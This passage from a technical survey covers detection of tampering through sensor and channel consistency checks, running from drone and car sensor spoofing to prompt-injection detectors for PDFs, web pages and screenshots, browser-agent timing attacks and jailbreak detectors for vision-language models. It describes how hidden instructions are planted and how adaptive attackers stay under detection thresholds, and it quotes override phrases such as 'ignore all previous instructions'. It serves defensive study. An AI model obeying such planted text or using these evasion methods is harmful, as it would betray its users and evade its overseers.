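| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 919 | 52% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 920 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 920 | 1% |

About nine in ten of the tool's alarms are real in one setting, and about one in ten in another. The 0.092% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 3 false alarms in 3,257 papers. That count is compatible with a true rate of about 0.02% to 0.27%. If one document in 10,000 is manipulated, the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from one in 28 to one in three.

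People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they interpret an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a hypothetical computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches everything needs a false alarm rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, while raising its false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the share to about 2%, even with perfect detection. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms usually does more to make alarms reliable than catching a few more attacks.

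Operators will stop investigating alarms if most of them are false. Axelsson cited studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and expected that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

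A percentage is even less informative for a check that runs continuously. A car that compares its sensors ten times a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), recommend reporting the average time between false alarms instead, which here is 100 seconds. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses a related figure, the average run length, which is one divided by the false alarm rate, or 1,000 comparisons in this example.

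Raising the threshold far enough to make false alarms rare also lets much larger manipulations go undetected. One false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving means one in 36 million comparisons. If the errors follow a bell curve, that takes a threshold of about 5.5 standard deviations. In the distance example, an attacker could then shift the reading by 11 metres without triggering the alarm, up from 6. Real errors often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the threshold might have to be higher still.

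Making many comparisons at once also raises the threshold. For a 1% false alarm rate, a single comparison needs a threshold of about 2.6 standard deviations. Homaei and colleagues checked 20 ground sensors at each step and raised an alarm if any one of them deviated too far, so they needed about 3.5.

### Waiting for more evidence

Instead of raising the threshold, the builder can use a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only if the score stays high for several comparisons or for a set time. If each comparison had an independent 0.1% chance of a high score, two high scores in a row would occur about once every 28 hours of continuous driving, and three in a row about once every three years.

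Errors a tenth of a second apart are rarely independent, though. A reflection that causes a camera error at one moment is usually still there at the next. Suppose that half of all high scores are followed by another. The 36 high scores an hour then come in about 18 clusters, and nine of these last at least two comparisons. The two-in-a-row rule therefore gives nine false alarms an hour, about 250 times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

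*EKF Failsafe*, a documentation page for another open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, describes a rule of this kind. The software calculates separate scores for compass, position and velocity, and acts when any two stay above the threshold for one second. In one logged flight, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite position and velocity. Both scores rose above the threshold of 0.8, and the drone soon switched to landing. With a threshold nearer 1.0, a drone with a bad position estimate flies further before it lands. At 0.6, aggressive manoeuvres can trigger a landing when nothing is wrong.

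A car at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres while a persistence rule waits one second to confirm a disagreement. The rule also misses any manipulation that ends within that second. This may matter less than it seems, because many agents also ignore very brief signals. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, an error has to affect several camera or LiDAR frames before it misleads the software that tracks objects, and has to appear reliably in every frame before it misleads the software that predicts their motion. A persistence rule therefore gives up little protection if its waiting period is shorter than the time the agent needs to accept a false object.

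### Adding up small deviations

Persistence rules discard information, since a score just below the threshold counts the same as zero. A cumulative test keeps a running total, so that small deviations can add up to an alarm. The best-known version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Murguia and Ruths write it as

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − b)

The check raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, then resets *S* to zero. The constant *b* must be larger than the average untampered score, or *S* will eventually climb past the threshold even without tampering. If *b* is too large, the check misses small attacks.

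In the distance example, *z* is the squared score and averages 1 when nobody has tampered with the sensors. With *b* set to 1.5, the total tends to fall by 0.5 at each comparison and stays near zero. A constant false shift of 2 metres, or one standard deviation, raises the average *z* to 2, so the total grows by about 0.5 each time. With an alarm at 40, the test catches the shift after about 80 comparisons, or eight seconds. A rule that needs two scores above 3 in a row would take more than three minutes on average, assuming independent errors. A constant shift of less than about 1.4 metres does not make the total climb, so the cumulative test can miss it.

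Urbina and colleagues compared cumulative tests with single-comparison tests at a room-sized experimental water treatment plant. The attacker controlled the reading from a water-level sensor, knew how the check worked, and tried to make the tank overflow without raising an alarm. The attacker could spill a large amount of water under the single-comparison test unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented a spill at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms.

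Correlated errors weaken cumulative tests as well. Murguia and Ruths's method for tuning the threshold assumes that the noise at each moment is independent of earlier noise, so that random errors tend to cancel. A camera knocked slightly out of position makes the same error every time. If that error is 2 metres, the test in the example will raise an alarm about every eight seconds, as it would for an attack of the same size.

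### Slow attacks

An attacker gains little by changing a reading slowly when two sensors measure the same distance directly. A 10-metre error in one sensor produces a 10-metre disagreement, whether the attacker introduced it in a second or over an hour. Slow changes are more dangerous when a check compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier readings, because each change can stay within the noise while the false readings shift the prediction.

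Homaei and colleagues catch slow drift by also comparing readings several steps apart. In their simulation, an attacker could falsify a sensor's reported battery energy by an additional 0.05 joules at each step, well within the noise of a single comparison. After five steps, the error reaches 0.25 joules, just above the roughly 0.246 joules that noise would explain. A slower drift would need a longer window.

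An attacker who knows how the check works can still cause harm while staying below the threshold. At the water plant, Urbina and colleagues tested how long such an attacker would need to make the water acidic enough to damage equipment. No model of the process prevented the damage, which took less than three minutes with a simple model and more than five with the most detailed one. Murguia and Ruths show that if a process is unstable, meaning that small errors grow by themselves, an attacker who controls every sensor may be able to increase the error without limit and never raise an alarm. Tests that use recorded attacks can miss such weaknesses, because recorded attacks don't adjust to the threshold.

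Some systems also eventually accept a false signal if it persists. ArduPilot ignores satellite positions that differ too much from its prediction, but if the disagreement lasts long enough, usually about seven seconds, it resets its position to match the satellite reading. This makes sense when motion sensor errors have accumulated, but it can also let an attacker get a false position accepted by sustaining the spoofed signal. PX4 behaves similarly by default, but it has an alternative mode that avoids such resets while other position or velocity sources are available.

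### Disagreement without an attacker

PX4's documentation describes several ways a drone's sensors can disagree without an attack. Vibration is the most common reason a drone's height estimate drifts away from its satellite and altitude readings. Motion sensors change as they warm up, compasses lose their calibration, and tall buildings reflect satellite signals. A payload can block the sensor that measures distance to the ground.

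Two sensors can also disagree because they measure different things. When a drone climbs a hillside at a constant height above the ground, its downward distance sensor reports no change while its motion sensors report a climb. Both are correct, but PX4's consistency test may reject the distance readings. Similarly, if a camera and a LiDAR are mounted in different places on a car, a parked van may hide a cyclist from only one of them.

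When the inputs contain language, false alarms often come from errors in the software that converts speech or images to text. If one of two speech recognisers handles an accent badly, speakers with that accent will trigger more false alarms than others, and an average rate across all speakers will hide this. Software that reads text from images can misread blurred scans and small print. All three of Murray's false alarms came from such reading errors, two involving letters outside the English alphabet and one involving very small text.

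It is better to remove the innocent causes of these alarms before raising the threshold, because each cause removed allows a lower threshold and leaves an attacker less room. For vibration, PX4 advises mounting the autopilot on an isolating support first. Doubling the limit on the height sensor's deviation also helps, but it leaves the drone more exposed to errors in air pressure and satellite speed readings.

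### Setting the threshold from local data

A threshold should come from untampered data recorded where the agent will work. The builder calculates the score for each comparison and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of scores exceed it. Homaei and colleagues did this for radio signal loss before they collected any attack data. Their simulated recordings gave a threshold of 1.79 decibels, to which they added a 5% margin. They used separate runs for the evaluation. Theory had predicted 1.74 decibels, and a close match was expected because the simulated noise followed a bell curve exactly.

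In the same simulation, a limit that ignored noise led to false rejections. Homaei and colleagues first calculated the range of signal loss that was physically possible and rejected anything outside it. This rejected 23% of the measurements on untampered runs. Widening the range by 3.5 standard deviations removed all of these false rejections.

The recordings have to be long and varied enough to support the builder's claimed false-alarm rate. If 3,000 independent comparisons produce no false alarms, the builder can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. At ten comparisons a second, 3,000 comparisons take five minutes, but five minutes on one road in one kind of weather provides far fewer than 3,000 independent comparisons. The recordings need to include night, rain, worn equipment and the agent's full range of users.

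One threshold may not suit all these conditions. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a cumulative test to detect when a car meets situations unlike those its software was trained on, with a separate threshold for each driving mode. The separate thresholds detected changes sooner than a single one did, at the same or a lower false alarm rate. A builder can also set a different threshold for each response. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) enters a degraded mode when a sensor's deviation passes a first limit. It makes an emergency stop if the satellite and LiDAR positions both deviate beyond a higher limit, or if a sensor made by Kistler does so alone.

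The builder will have to repeat the calibration as conditions change, and some systems keep learning what is normal while they run. Axelsson points out that an attacker may teach such a system to treat malicious activity as normal. Likewise, if manipulated inputs enter the calibration data, the threshold will rise to accommodate them. The builder therefore needs an independent reason to trust that data, such as knowing that it was recorded on a supervised test drive or comes from documents by a known author.

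## Comparing the text of a document or web page with its rendered image

A single file can supply both channels for a check. Software can extract the text of a PDF or web page directly, or render the page as an image and read the words from that. The two readings usually match, but neither file format guarantees that they will.

A PDF stores each character as a numeric code. The font determines the shape displayed for each code, while a separate table maps the code to a letter so that people can search and copy the text. An author can also attach replacement text to a passage, a feature meant for accessibility. A page can therefore display "SAFE" while software extracts "FRAUD", an example from *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026).

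Liu and Ming collected 25 ways to make the text that software extracts from a PDF differ from the rendered page. Many add text that the reader can't see. Others change the letters that software extracts, or the order in which it extracts them, without adding hidden text. Liu and Ming used these methods to plant false claims in test files, which they gave to seven commercial AI services. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods worked at least once in ten attempts, and most of those worked nearly every time. When they removed the manipulation and left the visible page unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the false claim.

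The software that prepares the file for the model mattered more than the model itself. Through its API, Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 12 of the 25 attacks. Gemini's chat website was vulnerable to none when the file had one page, probably because the site passed the model an image. With a 120-page file, the site apparently switched to extracted text, and 21 of the attacks worked.

The text in a web page's code can differ from the rendered image for simpler reasons. The code often contains text that the browser doesn't draw, such as the items in a menu that opens only after a click. Style rules can also make text transparent, tiny or the same colour as the background.

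### Hidden instructions in real documents

Murray traces the problem to March 2023, when the researcher Mark Riedl added white text to his personal web page and Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated false information from it. Later that year, news media reported that job applicants were putting white text in their CVs to influence automated screening. By 2025, some authors were hiding requests for a positive review in their papers, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a language model. The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, found such requests in papers they had accepted.

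Not everyone who hides instructions wants a better score. One preprint told AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered", so that its authors could tell if a reviewer had used a language model. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that many site owners plant instructions to keep AI crawlers from reusing their content. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and added results from two other search services. Of the 15,387 instances they confirmed, people could not see 87%, and only 236 were definitely visible. (Most of the rest had disappeared by the time they checked.)

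Such instructions are still rare and usually fail. A search for known phrases found them on about one page in 124,000 in the main crawl, though it will have missed others. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise affected pages, even small models that received plain text obeyed at most 8% of the time. Because the instructions are so rare, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise more than 100 false alarms on that crawl for every page that contained them.

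### How PhantomLint compares the two readings

PhantomLint, Murray's tool, looks for instructions that are in the file but not in the image. Suppose an applicant has added "this candidate is well qualified" to a CV in white letters. The tool works as follows:

1. It divides the file into blocks of text, each roughly a paragraph.
2. It searches each block for suspicious wording. A small language model compares short stretches of text with a list of ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review", and marks any with a similar meaning.
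3. If it finds a match, it draws the smallest region of the page that contains the block.
4. It reads that image with Tesseract, an open-source program for character recognition.
5. It lists the words that are in the file but missing from the image.
6. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap with the suspicious ones.

The white sentence matches a phrase on the list, but Tesseract finds no words in that part of the page because it looks blank, so the tool raises an alarm. If the applicant had typed the sentence in black, Tesseract would have read it and the tool would not have raised an alarm.

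The small region in step 3 keeps the tool from matching hidden text to a visible copy elsewhere on the page. Murray's own paper, for example, quotes several of these prompts in plain view. If the tool compared whole pages, it could miss a hidden "ignore all previous instructions" because the same words appear visibly in another paragraph.

Steps 3 to 6 don't depend on how the text was hidden. Letters may be white, tiny, transparent, covered by a picture or outside the page, but in each case a person can't read them, and Tesseract shouldn't be able to either. A tool that looks for specific hiding methods has to anticipate each one. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser defence of this kind, which checks the style the browser will apply to each piece of text. It doesn't need character recognition, but the prototype mainly checks transparency and font size. In the pages that Khodayari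 and colleagues examined, transparency accounted for only 20 cases and tiny fonts for 1,358, while 2,397 used colours too close to the background.

PhantomLint still depends on some knowledge of file formats, because it can only compare text it has extracted. Murray had to enlarge the page boundaries and turn on hidden layers in PDFs so that the tool could find text there. On web pages, it examines the text inside the page but not comments in the code or the HTTP headers sent with the page. About half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in such headers. Those instructions can only influence an agent whose software passes headers to the model, so a builder should compare the image with exactly the text that the model receives.

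Tesseract is also an imperfect substitute for a human reader because it can read letters one shade off white on a white page, which a person would never notice. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast regions before reading them.

### What the tests of PhantomLint show

Murray first hid simple prompts in 26 synthetic documents, using nine hiding methods, and PhantomLint detected every prompt. It also detected the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, including 65 CVs and 42 preprints. Six other documents contained similar prompts in plain view, and the tool correctly did not flag them. On the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, it raised the three false alarms described earlier.

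Processing took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole conference. That is acceptable for screening submissions but far too slow for an agent that reads a new page every few seconds.

The perfect score on real documents probably overstates how well the tool works. Seventeen of the documents came from an earlier published list, and Murray found the other hundred or so by searching Google for phrases such as "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" and "GIVE THIS PAPER A POSITIVE REVIEW", which are also on PhantomLint's own list. A hidden prompt in unusual words was less likely to turn up in the search and less likely to trigger step 2. The score is therefore good evidence that the image comparison works on real files once the tool has found suspicious wording, but much weaker evidence of how often the tool finds that wording.

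The ICML test doesn't settle this either. The organisers had found hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the published versions. The papers' authors may have removed them, or the tool may have missed them.

The phrase list also means the tool can detect only hidden instructions. The false claims that Liu and Ming planted weren't instructions. If a hidden line in an invoice gives a different account number, it won't match anything on the list, so PhantomLint will never render that part of the page.

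A builder could drop the phrase list and report every difference, but the text and image also differ in files that no one has manipulated. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) tested 126 cases in which formatting in a PDF carried meaning, such as a line through deleted words. Plain text extraction found the words in 107 cases but preserved the formatting in none. In 18 cases, the words were missing from the file's text, so only the image contained them. Closed menus on web pages would cause more false alarms.

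Comparing words also misses some real differences. If a contract has a line through the word "not", the file and the image may both yield "not", although a person would read the clause without it. PhantomLint also doesn't check the order of words. If software reads a table of names and payments in the wrong order, it may assign a payment to the wrong person, yet every word will still be in the image. The tool looks only for words in the file that are missing from the image, so it won't report an instruction that appears only inside a photograph.

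### What a detector misses with only one reading

Many products inspect only the extracted text, which doesn't show where the letters were on the page or whether anyone could see them. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs for *CrackedPDFs* and hid instructions in a third of them. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, which received only the extracted text, detected 25% of the hidden instructions in the test set.

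A second detector combined the wording with information from the PDF's drawing commands, such as how much text was white, tiny or off the page. It detected 971 of 973 files with hidden instructions and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 clean ones. Detectors that used only the drawing commands did much worse, so the wording and the evidence of hiding were both needed. But this detector learns the signs of particular hiding methods instead of checking the rendered page, so it may not recognise a new method.

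Conversely, a detector that reads only the image misses a well-hidden instruction, because the instruction doesn't appear in the image. Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue this without measuring it, but it follows from the definition of hidden text.

The tests used synthetic one-page files and no adaptive attackers. A simple text-only model got a perfect score on these files by learning artificial phrases that the generator had put in the manipulated ones, which shows how easily a synthetic test can mislead. When the instructions were spelled out in an acrostic, the combined detector scored the manipulated file higher than its clean twin only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. At the detector's false alarm rate of 4%, a conference the size of ICML would have to investigate about 130 innocent papers.

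### Page structure and screenshots

An agent that uses a browser can observe a page through its structure or through a screenshot. The structure, called the DOM, is the tree of text, links and buttons that the browser builds from the page's code. The screenshot is a picture of the page as the browser draws it. An agent reading the DOM can refer to a button by name, but it may not understand what an image shows. A screenshot shows the agent roughly what a person would see, but the agent has to work out from the pixels where to click.

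Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-source agents in *Atomicity for Agents*. Browser-Use, WebVoyager and Midscene can use both the page's structure and a screenshot. Agent-E uses only the structure, and most of the others, including demonstration agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, use only screenshots. An agent that receives both may combine them without comparing them, and Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mind the Web* that the second input then gives an attacker another way to attack the agent.

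*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors including two that use the same model, GPT-4o. PromptArmor gives the model the page as text, and the other detector gives it a screenshot. The table shows the share of manipulated pages missed by each of these and by the paper's own method, also called WebSentinel.

| Manipulation | GPT-4o with text | GPT-4o with screenshot | WebSentinel |
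|---|---|---|---|
| Added or duplicated form | 1.8% | 84.7% | 1.2% |
| Pop-up window | 65.3% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Comment or issue report | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Slightly altered pixels | 11.4% | 99.9% | 0.8% |

Checking the text worked better for forms and altered pixels, because these attacks left traces in the page's code but changed little that was visible. Checking the screenshot worked better for pop-ups. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found the same difference. Text detectors missed nearly all pop-ups, while GPT-4o recognised 75% of them from screenshots. An agent that raised an alarm when either check found something suspicious would miss no more than the lower of the first two figures in each row, but it would raise the false alarms of both detectors.

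WebSentinel examines a page's code and doesn't compare the text with the screenshot. It picks out parts that attackers often use, such as forms, pop-ups and comments, and uses a language model to check whether each part fits the rest of the page. A second form for entering the same password, for example, would look out of place. Its overall accuracy was 99.1%. When an automated attacker adjusted its text to get past the check, WebSentinel missed 2% of the pages instead of 0.7%, and the attack success rate fell from 64% to 6%.

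Those results may not carry over to new attacks, because the parts that WebSentinel picks out closely match the five attacks in the test. For instance, it finds altered pixels by looking for a command that redraws part of the page. None of the clean test pages contained that command, so the test doesn't show how WebSentinel would treat a legitimate page that uses it, such as an online photo editor.

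An agent that receives only screenshots has no page structure to compare them with. It is less exposed to hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, because such text rarely shows up in a screenshot. But an attacker can still show it a misleading pop-up or alter an image, and the defence then has to rely on the screenshot alone.

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this situation. The detector measures how much fine detail the screenshot contains, because manipulated images in the paper's tests tended to be unusually smooth. It also extracts the text twice, once from the original image and once after inverting the brightest areas to bring out faint letters, and searches both results for instructions or requests for passwords. It takes 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o.

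SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 9%, while GPT-4o detected 55% with almost no false alarms. SnapGuard's detection rate ranged from 82% for one set of misleading pop-ups and messages to 13% for one kind of altered screenshot. It raised false alarms on 14% of ordinary screenshots, as opposed to single images, which would interrupt an agent on about one page in seven.

Results for the same attack can also differ between studies. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the pages with added forms in Du and colleagues' test, but only 15% in Wang and colleagues' test. A builder should therefore test a detector on pages like those the agent will visit.

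### When the page changes before the click

Even if the text and the rendered image agree, the page can change before the agent acts, because a language model needs several seconds to choose its next step. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent on ten desktop tasks and found an average gap of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the click, with a range of 3 to 13 seconds.

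Jiang and colleagues tested how a website could exploit this gap. In one case, a user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The agent saw a price of $500, the price rose to $700 while the model was processing the page, and the agent bought the ticket anyway. All ten agents failed tests of this kind. Seven also clicked the wrong thing when a pop-up or advertisement moved to where the intended button had been. The other three avoided this because they selected the button by its identity in the page structure instead of its position on the screen.

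The defence monitors the page's structure and layout while the model generates its next action, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. All 14 test cases caused a failure without the defence, and none did in ten attempts each with it. A written warning to the model made no difference. The defence adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and shortens the time in which a change can go undetected from about ten seconds to 0.13. But it can't distinguish malicious changes from ordinary ones, so a page that keeps refreshing its advertisements may repeatedly interrupt the agent.

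Xu studied an attacker who already has a program running on the user's computer, which is a stronger assumption than control of one website. Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click, compares it with the first, and checks for new windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen. In another 45 trials, the attack placed an invisible element over the button, so the page looked the same but the click went elsewhere. The defence raised only one alarm in those trials, by coincidence. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

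Each defence can detect a change that the other misses. Monitoring the page structure can reveal an invisible element, and a second screenshot can reveal a window from another program. An agent that faces both threats needs to check both the page structure and the screenshot just before it acts, and to capture them at the same moment. Otherwise, a rotating advertisement could make the text and the screenshot disagree on a page that nobody has tampered with.

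### Malicious text in plain view

Comparing a page's text with its rendered image can't expose malicious text that the page shows openly. Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of attack on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator. The attacker controlled only a comment, an advertisement or similar content on a page that the agent visited. The text presented a harmful step as a helpful part of the user's task, rather than ordering the agent to ignore its instructions. The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the intended harm, such as leaking a password or posting under the user's name.

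This kind of text may be more common than the 236 visible cases that Khodayari and colleagues found. They searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed a comment that merely recommends a website.

To catch malicious text that is visible on the page, a detector has to judge the text's content or its author. WebSentinel judges content, and it detected all 84 test pages with malicious comments or issue reports. An agent can also mask text from untrusted authors before the model reads it, whether or not the text looks suspicious.

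## Comparing image and text inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model receives both images and text, so a builder can also look for tampering in how the model interprets them. This can reveal manipulations that character recognition misses. For example, an attacker can change a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, yet cause the model to describe a scene that doesn't match the photograph. Character recognition would miss this change because the photograph contains no hidden words.

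### Comparing models trained on different data

An early version of this idea used hospital records. *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2020) studied a language model that reads a patient's discharge summary and predicts whether the patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. An attacker who changed at most 8% of the words could make the prediction wrong almost 80% of the time.

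Their defence, MATCH, adds a second model that makes the same prediction from 90 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, taken over the last 120 hours of the stay. MATCH compares the two models' internal representations of the patient and raises an alarm if

‖p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂))‖ > δ

*m₁* is the written summary and *m₂* is the list of measurements. *F₁* and *F₂* extract each model's representation just before its final prediction. *p₁* and *p₂* convert these representations into comparable lists of numbers, and the double bars denote the distance between the lists. The threshold δ comes from clean records. In tests, MATCH detected altered summaries better than a check for misspelled words.

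IBM's patent application for the method, *Using multimodal model consistency to detect adversarial attacks* (Molloy, Park and colleagues, 2021), includes an example in which changing "today" to "tonight" in the summary changes the prediction. Heart rate readings can't show which word is correct, but the check can still work if the altered word pushes the text model's representation away from the one that normally accompanies such measurements. The check therefore detects distorted interpretations and will miss a false statement that barely changes the representation.

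The patent application assumes that an attacker can't realistically alter several kinds of data at once. This is plausible in a hospital where an outside company transcribes the summaries and bedside monitors record the measurements, but less so on a web page with a single author.

### Redrawing the picture from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's description of a picture by turning it back into a picture. The protected model writes a caption, and an image generator draws a new picture from it. Other neural networks, called image encoders, then turn both pictures into embeddings, and the check raises an alarm if the embeddings are too far apart. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the model captions it "a red bus", the generator will draw a bus, while the encoders will still recognise a dog in the original.

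Fares and colleagues avoided comparing the photograph directly with the caption because models that embed text and images together often treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. When the researchers tried a direct comparison, it classified only 51% to 62% of images correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

MirrorCheck's accuracy depended on the model it protected. On equal numbers of clean and manipulated images, the randomised version described below reached 99% for one attack on the captioning model BLIP-2, but only 67% for MiniGPT-4. With MiniGPT-4, the average similarity between a photograph and its redrawn version was 0.60 for clean photographs and 0.51 for manipulated ones. With the model UniDiffuser, the averages were 0.74 and 0.41. Clean and manipulated images get similar scores if the captions are vague or the attack barely changes them.

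Despite these accuracies, MirrorCheck can raise many false alarms. In one typical configuration, it detected about 91% of manipulated images but also wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 is manipulated, only about 1% of the images it flags will be manipulated. The full process took 15 seconds per image, mostly to generate the new picture and compare it with the original. A faster generation setting cut this to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss in detection.

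An attacker who knows about MirrorCheck can look for an alteration that produces the false caption and keeps the two pictures similar. To make this harder, the randomised version picks its image generator and encoders at random each time and adds a little noise to the encoders. Fares and colleagues tested it against an attacker with full access to the model and the check. Accuracy exceeded 98% with seven or more encoders, but the test used only ten images, each with a target caption. Even a check that caught all ten attacks could have a true detection rate as low as about 74%.

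MirrorCheck did less well in another test. When it used a single encoder and the attacker knew which one, its accuracy was 55%, and adding noise to the encoder lowered this to 50%. With five encoders, all known to the attacker, accuracy was 75% without the noise and 85% with it. MirrorCheck's resistance to informed attackers therefore depends heavily on using several encoders, preferably including some the attacker can't identify.

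Even against an uninformed attacker, the check only covers what is in the caption. If someone changes one digit on a price tag, the caption may still be "a kettle with a price tag", and the redrawn picture will look similar enough to the original to pass. A picture that openly shows false information also passes, because the caption describes it correctly.

### When manipulation makes the channels agree

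Many checks for vision-language models target *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. One kind of jailbreak combines a harmful question with a picture whose pixels the attacker has altered to weaken the model's refusal. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that the alterations made these pictures match the harmful question more closely in meaning than clean pictures did, judging by their embeddings.

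The similarity varied too much from question to question for one threshold to separate altered pictures from clean ones. Their detector, CIDER, therefore removes noise from the picture and measures how much the similarity falls:

drop = similarity(question, original picture) − similarity(question, denoised picture)

An altered picture loses some of its harmful content when CIDER denoises it, so it changes more than a clean picture does. CIDER detected about 80% of 800 manipulated pairs and added about one second per input. With LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the attack success rate fell from 60% to zero.

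But performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 30%, even though Xu and colleagues had set the threshold so that 95% of clean pairs would pass. Those pairs combined harmful questions with unrelated photographs. In ordinary use, people ask about what a photograph shows, so removing detail may make the photograph less similar to the question even when nobody has tampered with it. Xu and colleagues attribute the lost performance to refusing the whole request after an alarm. When they gave the model the denoised picture instead of refusing, performance recovered but the defence became much weaker.

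### How FlowGuard compares three runs

FlowGuard measures how the model's prediction changes when it combines the picture with the text. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, presented it at ICML. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. FlowGuard runs the model three times and records the probabilities for the first token of the answer:

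- *P_text* comes from the question without the picture.
- *P_image* comes from the picture with a neutral request, "Describe this image".
- *P_both* comes from the picture and the question together.

The first token often shows whether the model is about to comply or refuse, since an answer that begins with "Sure" usually continues differently from one that begins with "Sorry". FlowGuard calculates four numbers from these three sets of probabilities:

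visual uniqueness = D(P_both ‖ P_text)

text uniqueness = D(P_both ‖ P_image)

redundancy = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)

synergy = [H(P_text) + H(P_image)] ÷ 2 − H(P_both)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) ÷ Q(w)]

The sum runs over every token *w*. The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and large if *P* gives a high probability to tokens that have a low probability under *Q*. Visual uniqueness therefore measures how much adding the picture changes the prediction made from the question alone, and text uniqueness measures how much adding the question changes the prediction made from the picture alone.

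*JSD*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, so it is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. Redundancy is 1 when the text-only and image-only runs make identical predictions, and 0 when they have no likely tokens in common. Of the four, redundancy is the closest to an ordinary cross-channel check.

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(P) = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

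It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Synergy is positive if the model is more certain with both inputs than it is, on average, with one, and negative if it is less certain.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only "cat" and "dog" is asked "What animal is this?" Without the picture, it gives each word a probability of 50%. It gives "cat" 90% from the picture alone and 95% from both inputs. Visual uniqueness is then 0.71 and text uniqueness 0.02, because the answer comes mostly from the picture. Redundancy is 0.85 and synergy is 0.45, so combining the inputs makes the model more certain, as it usually does for an innocent question.

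FlowGuard passes the four numbers to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. The method repeatedly splits the data at random until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer splits, which gives them a higher anomaly score. FlowGuard blocks the answer if the score exceeds 0.5. Yeon and colleagues trained the forest on 10,000 pairs of photographs and questions, with no attacks among them. About 2,000 pairs would have given nearly the same result.

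Leaving attacks out of the training data helped FlowGuard recognise new ones. Yeon and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same four numbers, using examples of known attacks. Its AUROC was 0.98 on the collection that supplied those examples, but 0.61 and 0.56 on two other collections of attacks. FlowGuard's isolation forest scored 0.92, 0.88 and 0.89 on the same three collections.

### What FlowGuard's tests found

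Yeon and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on LLaVA, some through the text, some through the picture and some through both. The strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence, but no attack succeeded more than 14.2% of the time with FlowGuard. FlowGuard had an overall AUROC of 0.942 and a false alarm rate of 2.4%, and took about 1.3 seconds to check each input.

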